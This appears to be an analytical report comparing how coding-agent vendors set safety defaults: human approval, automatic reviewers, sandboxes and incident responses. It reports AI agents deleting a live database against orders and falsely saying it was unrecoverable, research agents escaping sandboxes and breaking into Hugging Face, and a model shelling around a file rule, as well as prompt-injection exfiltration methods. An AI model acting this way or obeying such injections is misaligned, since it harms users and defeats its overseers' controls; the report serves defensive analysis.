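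These answers are self-reported. It can be reasonable to approve a familiar, harmless command without reading it, but that doesn't excuse the 21 percent who said they often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without looking closely.

Some experienced users watch the agent work instead of approving each action. Anthropic found that they approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more. Watching can stop an agent that is heading in the wrong direction, but it is little use against a single command that sends out a password in under a second.

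### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work in a prepared test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

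The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also counted the cases where they disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, so the two together would have blocked 89.6 percent.

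Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. Fatigue can explain that fall, but not why testers approved five in six dangerous commands near the start. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared because none of their own files were at risk.

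That is the study's main weakness, because a developer working on a real project has something to lose and knows what the agent is supposed to be doing. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result a week before making automatic review the default. The planted commands were obvious, which probably made them easier for the reviewer than the ambiguous requests that come up in ordinary work. The experiment measured only missed dangers, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100 percent.

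People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the excessive ones. In a second group, a model let routine actions through and passed the rest to the person, including all seven excessive ones. That group blocked 53.9 percent. A third group set its own rules in advance and did worst, mainly because people chose "ask me" and then approved the excessive actions when asked.

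Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and no participant saw more than 18 of them. Nothing real was at stake in either Yan's study or Anthropic's, and a lounge pass matters less than a deleted database, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. But Yan's result suggests that people can refuse a good share of unwanted actions when they understand what they are being asked to approve.

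Coding agents often don't give users a chance to judge an action before it runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 public reports in which agents damaged or leaked files, or could have done so, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking them. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file.

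Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. This supports the experiment's result only weakly, because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work, and because a model graded the harm.

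### What automatic reviewers miss

Both companies have published several tests of their reviewers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for an early version, from before it became the default.

| Test | Source | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Planted commands | Anthropic | 89 percent |
| Real actions that went too far | Anthropic | 83 percent |
| Invented attempts to send out data | Anthropic | 94.3 percent |
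| Invented attacks, after improvements | Anthropic | 93 percent |
| Invented actions that went too far | Trębacz and colleagues | 90.3 percent |
| Invented prompt injections | Trębacz and colleagues | 99.3 percent |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | Trębacz and colleagues | 96.1 percent |

The lowest score comes from the only test that used real mistakes by an agent. That test had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. The 99.3 percent for prompt injection excludes some kinds of attack, such as destructive deletions. With those included, the figure is 90.2 percent, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious enough to block.

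Anthropic's reviewer could have caught more dangerous actions. It works in two stages, a quick filter followed by slower reasoning about anything the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6 percent of the real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. Anthropic accepted weaker protection so that users would have less reason to turn it off, as npm did when it chose to skip unapproved scripts instead of stopping the installation.

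In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automatic reviewer correctly identified a command as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that for someone who checks every action carefully, automatic review is "arguably a regression".

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, the automatic reviewer denied 7 of the 720 actions it received, and Codex stopped for a person roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the reviewer's approvals were mistakes.

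Trębacz and colleagues warn that automatic review does not guarantee security. OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer is also not designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

Another weakness is that the text of a command may not reveal what it will do. `make clean` deletes temporary files in one project and could delete the source code in another, depending on a file not named in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five automatic systems that judge actions by their text. With these systems, between 14.8 and 18.8 percent of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7 percent with no approval.

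The researchers' own system runs each command in a sandbox without a network connection, shows a reviewer what changed, and undoes the changes if the reviewer rejects them. With it, 6.7 percent of tasks ended in harm. In a second test, with harm hidden inside ordinary-looking tools, the same reviewer blocked 62 percent of harmless tools without seeing their effects, but only 1 percent after seeing them. The tests didn't include an attacker who adapts, for instance by delaying the damage until after the check.

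### How a sandbox limits harm

Suppose a hidden instruction causes an agent to try to send the user's password file to a stranger. Human approval stops this only if the person notices the danger in the approval prompt, and automatic review stops it only if the reviewer recognises the command as theft. In a sandbox that can't read the file or open a network connection, the command fails even if the agent, the user and the reviewer have all been fooled.

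The difference is clearest when the user has been tricked. If the user pastes in malicious instructions from an email, a reviewer that checks actions against the user's wishes will treat them as the user's own request. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access can reliably prevent theft in that case.

Sandboxes also reduce interruptions, because an agent can work freely inside them. Anthropic reports 84 percent fewer permission prompts with its sandbox. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland at Cursor, reports that sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than others. Neither figure measures harm prevented, but people might review prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. An 84 percent cut would turn 50 prompts into eight, and people in the tester study were more alert early in a session, though they still missed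 most of the dangerous commands.

Sandboxes can make ordinary work fail, because building or testing a program often needs access that nobody expected. Betts and colleagues found that a simple sandbox would block such commands and disrupt the agent's work. Cursor's agents also kept retrying blocked commands until the company changed the error messages to explain which limit was responsible. On Windows, Cursor had to run its Linux sandbox inside a Linux environment, because Windows lacked suitable tools for confining general developer software.

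Anthropic had other problems with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the part that runs the agent outside and kept code execution inside. Customers' security teams also complained that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

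When a product offers to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, a person or an automatic reviewer has to decide again, which brings back the weaknesses the sandbox was supposed to avoid. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that sandboxes poorly suited to the work contributed to 41 of its 290 reports. These sandboxes blocked legitimate tasks such as builds and tests while leaving valuable files exposed, and repeated offers to bypass them led some users to switch them off.

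Even a sandbox with no exceptions can't protect the files an agent needs to change. Of the cases where the study could tell how far the harm reached, 42 percent involved files outside the project. Confining the agent to its project could have prevented many of those, but not most of the others. Backups matter for the others, since 40 percent of the cases with a known outcome involved at least some permanent loss.

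### Fixed limits or a model's judgement

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, the developer and blogger Simon Willison argued that coding agents should run by default in a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. He was unconvinced by AI-based defences against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature", so the same attack can fail once and succeed the next time. Auto mode also let agents install any package that a project already listed, so it would not stop a malicious new release of one of those packages.

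Prompt injection is more likely to succeed when attackers can try repeatedly. Anthropic reports that in one test, about 0.1 percent of single attempts succeeded against its model Claude Opus 4.7. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went, the success rate rose to between 5 and 6 percent. Those figures measure the model's own resistance, without a separate reviewer, but a reviewer that is also a model is vulnerable to repeated attempts too.

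Anthropic replied that its defences work in practice. According to Willison, Cat Wu of Anthropic said in July that almost everyone at the company used auto mode and that it had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Anthropic then published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which all 720 prompt injection attempts failed against each of three Claude models in auto mode. This is good evidence that the product as a whole resists prompt injection, but not that the reviewer helps, because an average of only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks turned off.

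In the same test, 19 percent of attacks on Codex succeeded when it had full access, compared with 5.8 percent when it used its sandbox and automatic reviewer. Together, the two protections cut the success rate by more than two-thirds, but the results don't show how much each contributed.

OpenAI argues that automatic review can make distinctions that fixed limits cannot. A network rule either permits uploads to a site or blocks them, whereas a reviewer can allow only the uploads that the user asked for. People can also set fixed limits incorrectly. Anthropic learned that allowing a website gives an attacker access to every function the site offers, including file uploads. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a sandbox limits risk only if someone has configured it correctly.

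Willison's case is strongest for access that a job doesn't require. An agent fixing a web page doesn't need the user's bank records, so blocking access to them doesn't hinder its work and requires no judgement. His case is weaker when the job requires dangerous access. An agent that maintains a database has to be able to change it, and a sandbox can't distinguish a requested deletion from a mistaken one.

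The companies accept much of this. Anthropic says that any probabilistic defence will miss something, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* tells users to combine the reviewer with a well-designed sandbox. The remaining dispute is over which protection should be on by default. As a default, a reviewer has a commercial advantage over a sandbox, whichever is safer. In Anthropic's test, the reviewer wrongly stopped 0.4 percent of harmless actions, and the agent could usually find another way, while a sandbox can stop a project from building at all until someone changes its settings.

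## Agent incidents and what changed after them

Six of the best-known incidents involving AI agents happened between July 2025 and October 2026. After one of them, the deletion of a database at Replit, the company restricted what its agent could change by default for new users. The others mostly led companies to fix how they publish software or run research.

One reason is that different kinds of incident created pressure to change different defaults. When an agent does damage by accident, the relevant default is how much it can access. When an attacker works through an agent, the malicious instructions often arrive in an ordinary software release, so the defaults for publishing and installing software matter too. When a laboratory loses control of a model it is testing, the limits that failed are the laboratory's own, which customers never used.

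### Replit's deleted database

Replit lets people build and publish apps by describing them to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app there. The app used one database for both testing and live records, and the agent could change it directly.

According to SaaStr, Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, warning it eleven times in capital letters. Nothing enforced that instruction. The agent deleted the live data, which covered about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, and then claimed that nobody could restore it. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

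Replit responded within days. Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July, according to SFist (2025). Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically, TechTarget reports. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025) dates the first release of this feature to 21 July, as a beta for new apps. These apps used a development database by default, and developers had to move changes into the live one themselves, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

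Replit was already working on the change, which may explain the lag of only three days. An earlier company post on safety, which Plushcap summarises, had announced the same separation of databases. The post is undated but seems to belong to a safety launch that Replit (2025) held on 16 May. Lemkin's complaint therefore probably sped up the change rather than causing it. The same post also announced an operating-system sandbox to stop the agent from erasing key files, but this would not protect a database that the agent has permission to change.

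The July release was also a beta, so it doesn't count as a change of default here. A safer date for the change is 5 December 2025, 140 days after Lemkin's post, when Replit (2025) made its new database system standard for all new apps. According to Replit's documentation, this system normally creates a separate live database when a user publishes an app. On the older system, the user has to turn that on.

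The agent can now read a copy of the live data but can't directly modify the original. If it deletes a column from the development database, though, publishing the app still deletes that column from the live one. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and waits for the user's approval, so the protection here again depends on the user reading the warning.

Replit moved existing apps more slowly. Under the old system, a copied app could share a database with the original. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion.

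### The tampered Amazon Q extension

Five days before Lemkin's post, someone slipped instructions for wiping data into the code of Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reports that the affected extension for the VS Code editor had nearly one million installs.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the break-in to an access token with unsuitable permissions. The attacker used the token to change the extension's public code, and the build process automatically included the change in a release. The malicious code reached users but failed to run because of a syntax error. AWS found no damage to customers' systems, thanks to that error rather than to any limit on the agent.

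AWS replaced the token, removed the code and published a clean version within 12 days of the tampering. These steps restored the product to its earlier state, so they don't count as a tightening.

On 17 July, four days after the tampering, AWS began requiring Amazon Q to ask before running some commands that it had previously run without confirmation. AWS added more commands to the list on 29 July. Its *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) attributes both changes to reports from security researchers rather than to the tampering. The researchers had shown how attackers could use prompt injection to misuse those commands. Kiro, another AWS agent, received a similar fix on 1 August, but it applied only in Supervised mode, so people using Autopilot mode were as exposed as before.

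A later flaw followed the same course. In 2026 researchers found that a project's configuration files could make Amazon Q run commands when a developer opened the project. SC Media reports that AWS learned of the flaw on 20 April and released a patch 22 days later, on 12 May. SC Media says the commands ran without the user's consent, but AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) says the user first had to accept a prompt to trust the project. Both can be true, because a user can agree to trust a project without agreeing to a particular command in it.

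AWS made all these fixes without waiting for anyone to be harmed, probably because an extra confirmation for a few commands is far less disruptive than npm's block on install scripts was.

### The Nx attack and the agents already installed

Nx is a tool for building large software projects, installed about six million times a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen npm token to publish malicious versions of it, which stayed online for four hours. The install script in these versions collected passwords and access keys. It also looked for coding agents on the victim's machine, started them with their permission checks turned off, and prompted them to search for valuable files.

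The agents did not reliably help the attackers. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* examined data from more than a thousand victims and found that about half had at least one of the three agents the script looked for. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Some other Claude runs failed because the user first had to approve the option to skip permission checks. Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because the default settings confined Gemini to the folder it was working in.

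The Gemini result is the most useful for judging defaults. The attackers had already switched off its approval prompts, so no person could object, but the limit on which folders it could reach still applied. That limit does not depend on how a request is worded, whereas a model's refusal does, and Wiz saw the attackers reword their requests during the attack.

The agents helped steal files in fewer than a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files that Wiz collected contained fewer than 100 different working secrets. The ordinary part of the malware did far more damage. The attack exposed more than 2,000 verified secrets in all, and the attackers then used stolen tokens to make over 6,700 private code repositories public.

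The known changes after the attack came from Nx, not from the makers of the agents. Nx's editor extension had spread the malicious versions of the tool by automatically installing the newest one. By the next morning the Nx team had released an extension without that feature, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*. Within hours the team had also adopted trusted publishing and required two-factor authentication for every Nx package.

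An old default had helped the attackers get in. In February 2023, GitHub started giving automated jobs in new repositories read-only access to code by default. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* that GitHub did not update existing repositories, so Nx still had the older, looser setting two and a half years later. Someone who correctly forecast the 2023 change would have been wrong to conclude that it made Nx safer.

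### Cline's bug reports and Binance's internal tool

Cline is a coding agent that developers can install from npm. In December 2025 its makers set up another agent, based on Claude, to sort incoming bug reports. Any GitHub user could submit a report, and the agent could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* compares this to giving every GitHub user shell access.

The agent had few permissions of its own, but it shared some infrastructure with the process that published Cline's releases. An attacker who hid an instruction in a bug report could therefore get the publishing tokens. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026 and got no response. When Khan made it public on 9 February, Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

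Cline then tried to replace its tokens but deleted the wrong one for npm. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which stayed online for about eight hours. Its only addition was an install script that put OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's machine. Cline says the attacker took no user data, so the harm was unwanted software and some cleanup.

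Cline now publishes only through trusted publishing and has promised that any future automation of this kind will be able to read but not run commands. These changes don't affect what the Cline agent may do on a customer's machine. They didn't need to, because Cline had chosen the dangerous settings for its own project. Customers were exposed because npm still ran install scripts by default, and it would do so for another five months.

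The largest theft involving an agent had even less to do with customers' defaults. In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in November. Futurism's account of Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, with sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacking of Binance's own tool was the only new part of the attack.

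A company that builds a tool for its own staff also decides what the tool is allowed to access, so no vendor has a default setting to tighten. The theft could still affect products indirectly if large customers start asking for stricter settings.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had put the agents in a sandbox without internet access and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find material that would help them pass the test.

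The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and reached passwords and some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. Forlini (2026) adds in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they got into four accounts across four outside services. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

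OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. In late May, agents in training reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to discover that agents were misusing the same service, but they decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access and took the service offline. It made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents found another way out the next day.

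OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on 20 July and paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger sandboxes, a two-week pause in some training, and monitoring that uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Despite these measures, a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports.

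On 23 October OpenAI announced that its most capable ("frontier") models would no longer have internet access during training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the decision to the series of incidents. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company added in November that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

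This greatly tightened OpenAI's research practice but didn't change any customer's defaults. Developers who installed Codex on 22 October got the same permissions as those who installed it two days later. Codex had blocked network access for commands by default since 2025, and users who turned that access on could keep it.

The two settings also carry different risks. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have finished their safety training. The models that attacked Hugging Face also ran without the automatic reviewer and other safeguards in OpenAI's products. OpenAI argues that those safeguards would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore treats research, use by its own staff and public release as separate stages, each with its own protections.

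The episode supports the idea that owners act when the harm falls on them. OpenAI accepted delays and considerable computing costs within weeks of an incident that embarrassed it and damaged another company. The pressure to act is weaker when an agent deletes one customer's files.

### Registries of skills and tools

Agents can also download add-ons written by strangers. Some are skills, and others are tool servers, programs that give an agent a new ability, such as sending email. The registries that list these add-ons resemble npm in its early years, because newcomers can publish with few checks and an add-on may then use much of the agent's access.

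In September 2025, Koi Security reported what it considered the first malicious tool server, an npm package with the same name as a genuine tool from the email service Postmark. Early versions worked normally, but a later one secretly sent its author a copy of every email that an agent sent through it. A permission prompt would not have helped, because the user wanted to send the email.

The official registry of tool servers opened as a preview that month. It checks that publishers control the GitHub account or web domain in an entry's name, which makes it harder to pose as Postmark. It doesn't stop someone from publishing malicious code under their own name. The registry opened before Koi Security's report, so its identity check was not a response to the incident.

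In early 2026, publishing on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill registry, required little more than a GitHub account at least a week old. Attackers began uploading malicious skills in late January. Most of the ones researchers found included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that actually stole passwords. ClickFix attacks use similar fake instructions.

Two early measurements of the problem gave very different results:

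| Researchers | Skills checked | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 | 341 | 12 percent |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 2 percent |

Koi Security looked only at ClawHub, where a single campaign had uploaded nearly all the malicious skills Koi found. Snyk also included a second registry and counted only skills that a person had confirmed as malicious. It found serious security problems in another 13 percent or so of skills, but many of those could be careless mistakes. Neither company's share of malicious skills is a user's chance of installing one, because some skills are far more popular than others. Even the lower share is above the 1 percent Google gave as an upper limit for malware in Chrome's extension store.

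OpenClaw responded within two weeks of the first malicious uploads. It let users report suspicious skills, and on 7 February it announced that VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, would check every skill on ClawHub. The registry blocks skills that the scan flags as malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones, and repeats the scan daily.

This tightened security because it protects people who keep the default settings, but it doesn't limit what a skill can do once it passes the scan. OpenClaw's developers acknowledged that some harmful skills would pass, because a skill can mislead an agent with ordinary sentences that contain no malware.

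### The lags so far

Each count in the table starts from the first documented harm, or from the private report if a researcher found the problem before it harmed anyone. The table omits the Binance theft because no vendor is known to have changed a default after it.

| Case | Type | Starting event | Response | Lag | Customers' default tightened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Accident | Deletion made public, 18 July 2025 | Separate databases in beta, 21 July 2025 | 3 days | Not yet, because it was a beta |
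| Replit | Accident | Same | New system standard for new apps, 5 December 2025 | 140 days | Yes |
| Amazon Q | Attack | Tampering, 13 July 2025 | Clean version, by 25 July 2025 | Up to 12 days | No |
| Amazon Q | Researchers' report | 20 April 2026 | Patch, 12 May 2026 | 22 days | Yes, for one flaw |
| Nx | Attack | Malicious release, 26 August 2025 | Automatic installation removed, 27 August 2025 | 1 day | Yes, but not for an agent |
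| Cline | Researcher's report | 1 January 2026 | Bug-report agent removed, 9 February 2026 | 39 days | No |
| OpenAI | Containment failure | Agents escape, 8 July 2026 | Offline training announced, 23 October 2026 | 107 days | No |
| ClawHub | Attack | Malicious skills, late January 2026 | Scanning of all skills, 7 February 2026 | Under two weeks | Yes, for the registry |

These lags are far shorter than the years that most older practices took, but the two are not yet comparable. The older lags measure the time until a vendor restricted something users relied on. Most of the responses to agent incidents repaired a fault or changed a company's internal practice, which npm also did quickly in its early years. Replit's separation of databases is the only change to an agent product here that clearly restricted something users relied on and followed documented harm, and one case is too few to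 estimate a hazard rate.

The table also overrepresents fast responses, because an incident with no response has no lag to list. In August 2025, the attack on Nx showed that malware could start an installed agent with its permission checks off. More than 15 months later, Claude Code still had a mode that bypassed those checks. The mode was never the default, so the default did not need tightening, but a forecast that the attack would end such modes would not have come true by then.

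As with npm, the length of a lag can depend heavily on which event we count from. OpenAI's rule on offline training came 150 days after agents in training reached the internet in late May, 107 days after the agents' escape in July, and 33 days after the escape in September. Cline took 39 days to act on Khan's private report and half an hour to act on the public one.

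## Where the comparison with agents holds and where it fails

Vendors can change an agent's defaults much faster than npm or Docker changed theirs, but they have more to lose by restricting what an agent can reach. In the older cases, the people who controlled a default tightened it when leaving it alone would have hurt them more than the breakage caused by changing it. For agents the breakage is often worse, because broad access is much of what customers pay for.

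### Vendors can act quickly

No one controls whether developers pipe scripts into a shell, and many developers will get npm's new default only when Node.js bundles the npm version that includes it. By contrast, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor can each change their own agent's defaults in an ordinary release. In October 2026, Anthropic took 17 days to reverse a looser default for scripted runs.

Releasing software quickly doesn't make a company decide sooner to turn a safeguard on by default. Anthropic released Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025 and still had it off by default 14 months later. A lack of technology didn't cause the delay. Anthropic reports that the established parts of its containment systems, such as virtual machines and system-call filters, have been dependable, while a network proxy it wrote itself failed.

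Vendors move fastest when a fix barely inconveniences users. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws that let a project run code through Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust that project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for that agreement before reading the project's settings.

Even a few vendors can ship many different defaults. Plaskett (2026), in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, compared Claude Code, Cursor and Codex in May 2026 and found that controls could differ widely between the desktop and terminal versions of the same agent. Plaskett also found that a vulnerability in one company's agent often appeared in another's because the companies had made similar design choices. One attack could therefore put pressure on several vendors at once, as Shai-Hulud did with npm and pnpm.

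### Why an agent needs broad access

npm could block install scripts because few packages used them. It is harder to restrict an agent, because nobody knows in advance what access a task will need. An agent that is asked why a website is slow may have to read server logs, query a database and download a testing tool. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) left this problem open in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which asks how to set least privilege when an agent's actions aren't fully predictable.

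*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) describes the same difficulty with Azure SRE Agent, which Microsoft customers use to look after cloud services. Microsoft limits the agent's permissions and requires human approval for irreversible actions. But if a person had to approve every meaningful action, that person would still be running the system "one click at a time". So Microsoft put more of the controls in the environment around the agent, where the agent can't change them.

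Users are also coming to expect wider access for agents. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Its developers now routinely grant such access and get more done. This example concerns Anthropic's own staff, not the default for customers, but customers who see the same benefit will also resist losing access. Waiting may therefore make it harder to tighten access, because a restriction that would break little today could break much more in a year.

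### The lethal trifecta

Restricting an agent's access is hardest when the features that make it useful also let attackers steal data through it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three such features: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into sending out its user's private data.

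Prompt injection works because a language model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions in the text it reads. Suppose an assistant manages someone's email, and an attacker sends a message asking it to forward any password-reset emails to another address and delete them. The assistant has to read incoming mail, has access to the private inbox, and is allowed to forward messages, so the attacker can steal the emails without exploiting a flaw in the email program.

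Taking away any one of the three features prevents this kind of theft, but it also takes away useful work.

| Feature removed | Why the theft fails | Work the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | There is nothing worth stealing | Answer the user's email, work on private code |
| Untrusted content | The attacker's instructions never arrive | Read the web, incoming mail or strangers' bug reports |
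| A way to send data out | The stolen data stays where it is | Send messages, publish code, use most online services |

Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest part of the "lethal trifecta" to restrict, but even small gaps matter. His *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes an attack on the ordinary Claude chat app that Ayush Paul demonstrated in 2026. Claude could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. This stopped an attacker from having Claude add private data to an address and then visit it, but Paul found a way around it using links on his own website. Instructions on the site had Claude look for the user's profile by following links one letter at a time, so the sequence of visits spelled out the user's name, home city and employer.

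Anthropic responded by stopping the tool from following links on the pages it opens. This is a tightening because it reduces what the agent can do for every user. It makes ordinary research slightly clumsier, but Claude can still search and open the results, so users lost little.

Restrictions that limit functionality more have stayed optional. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT, which limits the outgoing requests that could carry stolen data. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, said it was "not meant for everyone" and removed some functionality. Willison praised the design but inferred that ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not robustly protect against determined data theft. Docker's user namespaces are also a useful defence that has stayed optional, because enabling them by default would disrupt too many people.

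An agent with no network connection can still delete its user's work, so network limits and deletion need separate forecasts.

An employee at Anthropic suggested that the company's August test results, in which no prompt injection succeeded against auto mode, amounted to "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He described a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download command looks routine, but it runs a second package that steals data, and he did not see how any reviewer could catch it. If the employee is right, Anthropic has less reason to limit what Claude Code can reach, which could delay a default sandbox for years.

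### An agent uses its owner's credentials

When npm wanted to limit stolen tokens, it could distinguish a token from a person with a security key. But an agent often uses its owner's logins, so a website may be unable to tell which of them is acting, and after a theft the log may contain only an authorised request.

Anthropic tested this danger in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic says a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same.

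One remedy is to keep the credentials away from the agent. Anthropic's Claude Cowork leaves them in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a temporary token with narrower rights. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's login.

NIST recommends giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them. A bank or code-hosting site could then let an agent read an account but not transfer money or delete a project. This would restrict agents even if their makers changed nothing, so a forecast about defaults has to specify whether it means those set by the agent's maker or by the service the agent uses. The work is at an early stage, and in October 2026 NIST was still publishing design principles for such systems, in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

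### A new model can undo an old limit

A script does what its author wrote, and a user can keep the same version for years. But an agent's behaviour can change whenever its maker supplies a new model, even if the settings stay the same.

Google's coding tool Antigravity gave an early example in November 2025. By default, it refused to open files that a project had excluded from version control, which often contain passwords. When its file tools failed to open one, the model found that it could print the same file with a shell command, which the rule didn't cover.

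Anthropic has seen similar behaviour in its own models. Some have escaped a sandbox to finish a task or searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The company says more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to block.

More capable models aren't necessarily more careful about untrusted code. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) asked assistants to install copies of six research programs. Some copies came with signatures or other evidence of origin, and some of that evidence came from the wrong source. The assistants opened such evidence in only 9 of 1,920 trials and never verified it. In a smaller set of trials with leading models, the most capable one also verified nothing. Requiring approval before each command didn't help.

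The task was only to install the software, so the result doesn't mean that the models would ignore an instruction to check. But it supports Shan's conclusion that the program running the model should do the checking. The vendor controls that default, and pnpm already has an optional check of this kind.

Because models change so often, vendors will have to reconsider agent defaults more often than Docker reconsidered its own. This gives them more chances both to tighten defaults and to undo earlier tightening. None of the 12 tightened defaults in the older record had returned to its old setting, but a forecaster shouldn't expect the same of agent defaults.

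### Rivals and large customers

Competition pushed pnpm to block install scripts after Bun did. Agent makers also compete partly on safety, but they compete on how much an agent can finish without help too. Trębacz and colleagues write that a team of expert agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission. If a company's strict default interrupts users, they may switch to a rival or turn the protections off. Competition therefore favours limits that users rarely notice and strongly discourages bringing back frequent prompts.

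Anderson's point about who bears the loss also applies to agents. If an agent leaks a customer's files, most of the immediate harm falls on the customer, and the vendor may not accept that its product is at fault. In November 2025 a researcher reported that attackers could make Google's Antigravity leak data through images in its replies. Google classed this as intended behaviour, but by late November it listed data theft by prompt injection among the known issues it was working to fix.

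Large customers have more influence than individuals and can act without waiting for the vendor. Plaskett describes rules that administrators can set in Claude Code to forbid particular actions. The rules apply before the automatic reviewer sees an action, and employees can't override them. Anthropic also lets administrators limit which folders Cowork can open.

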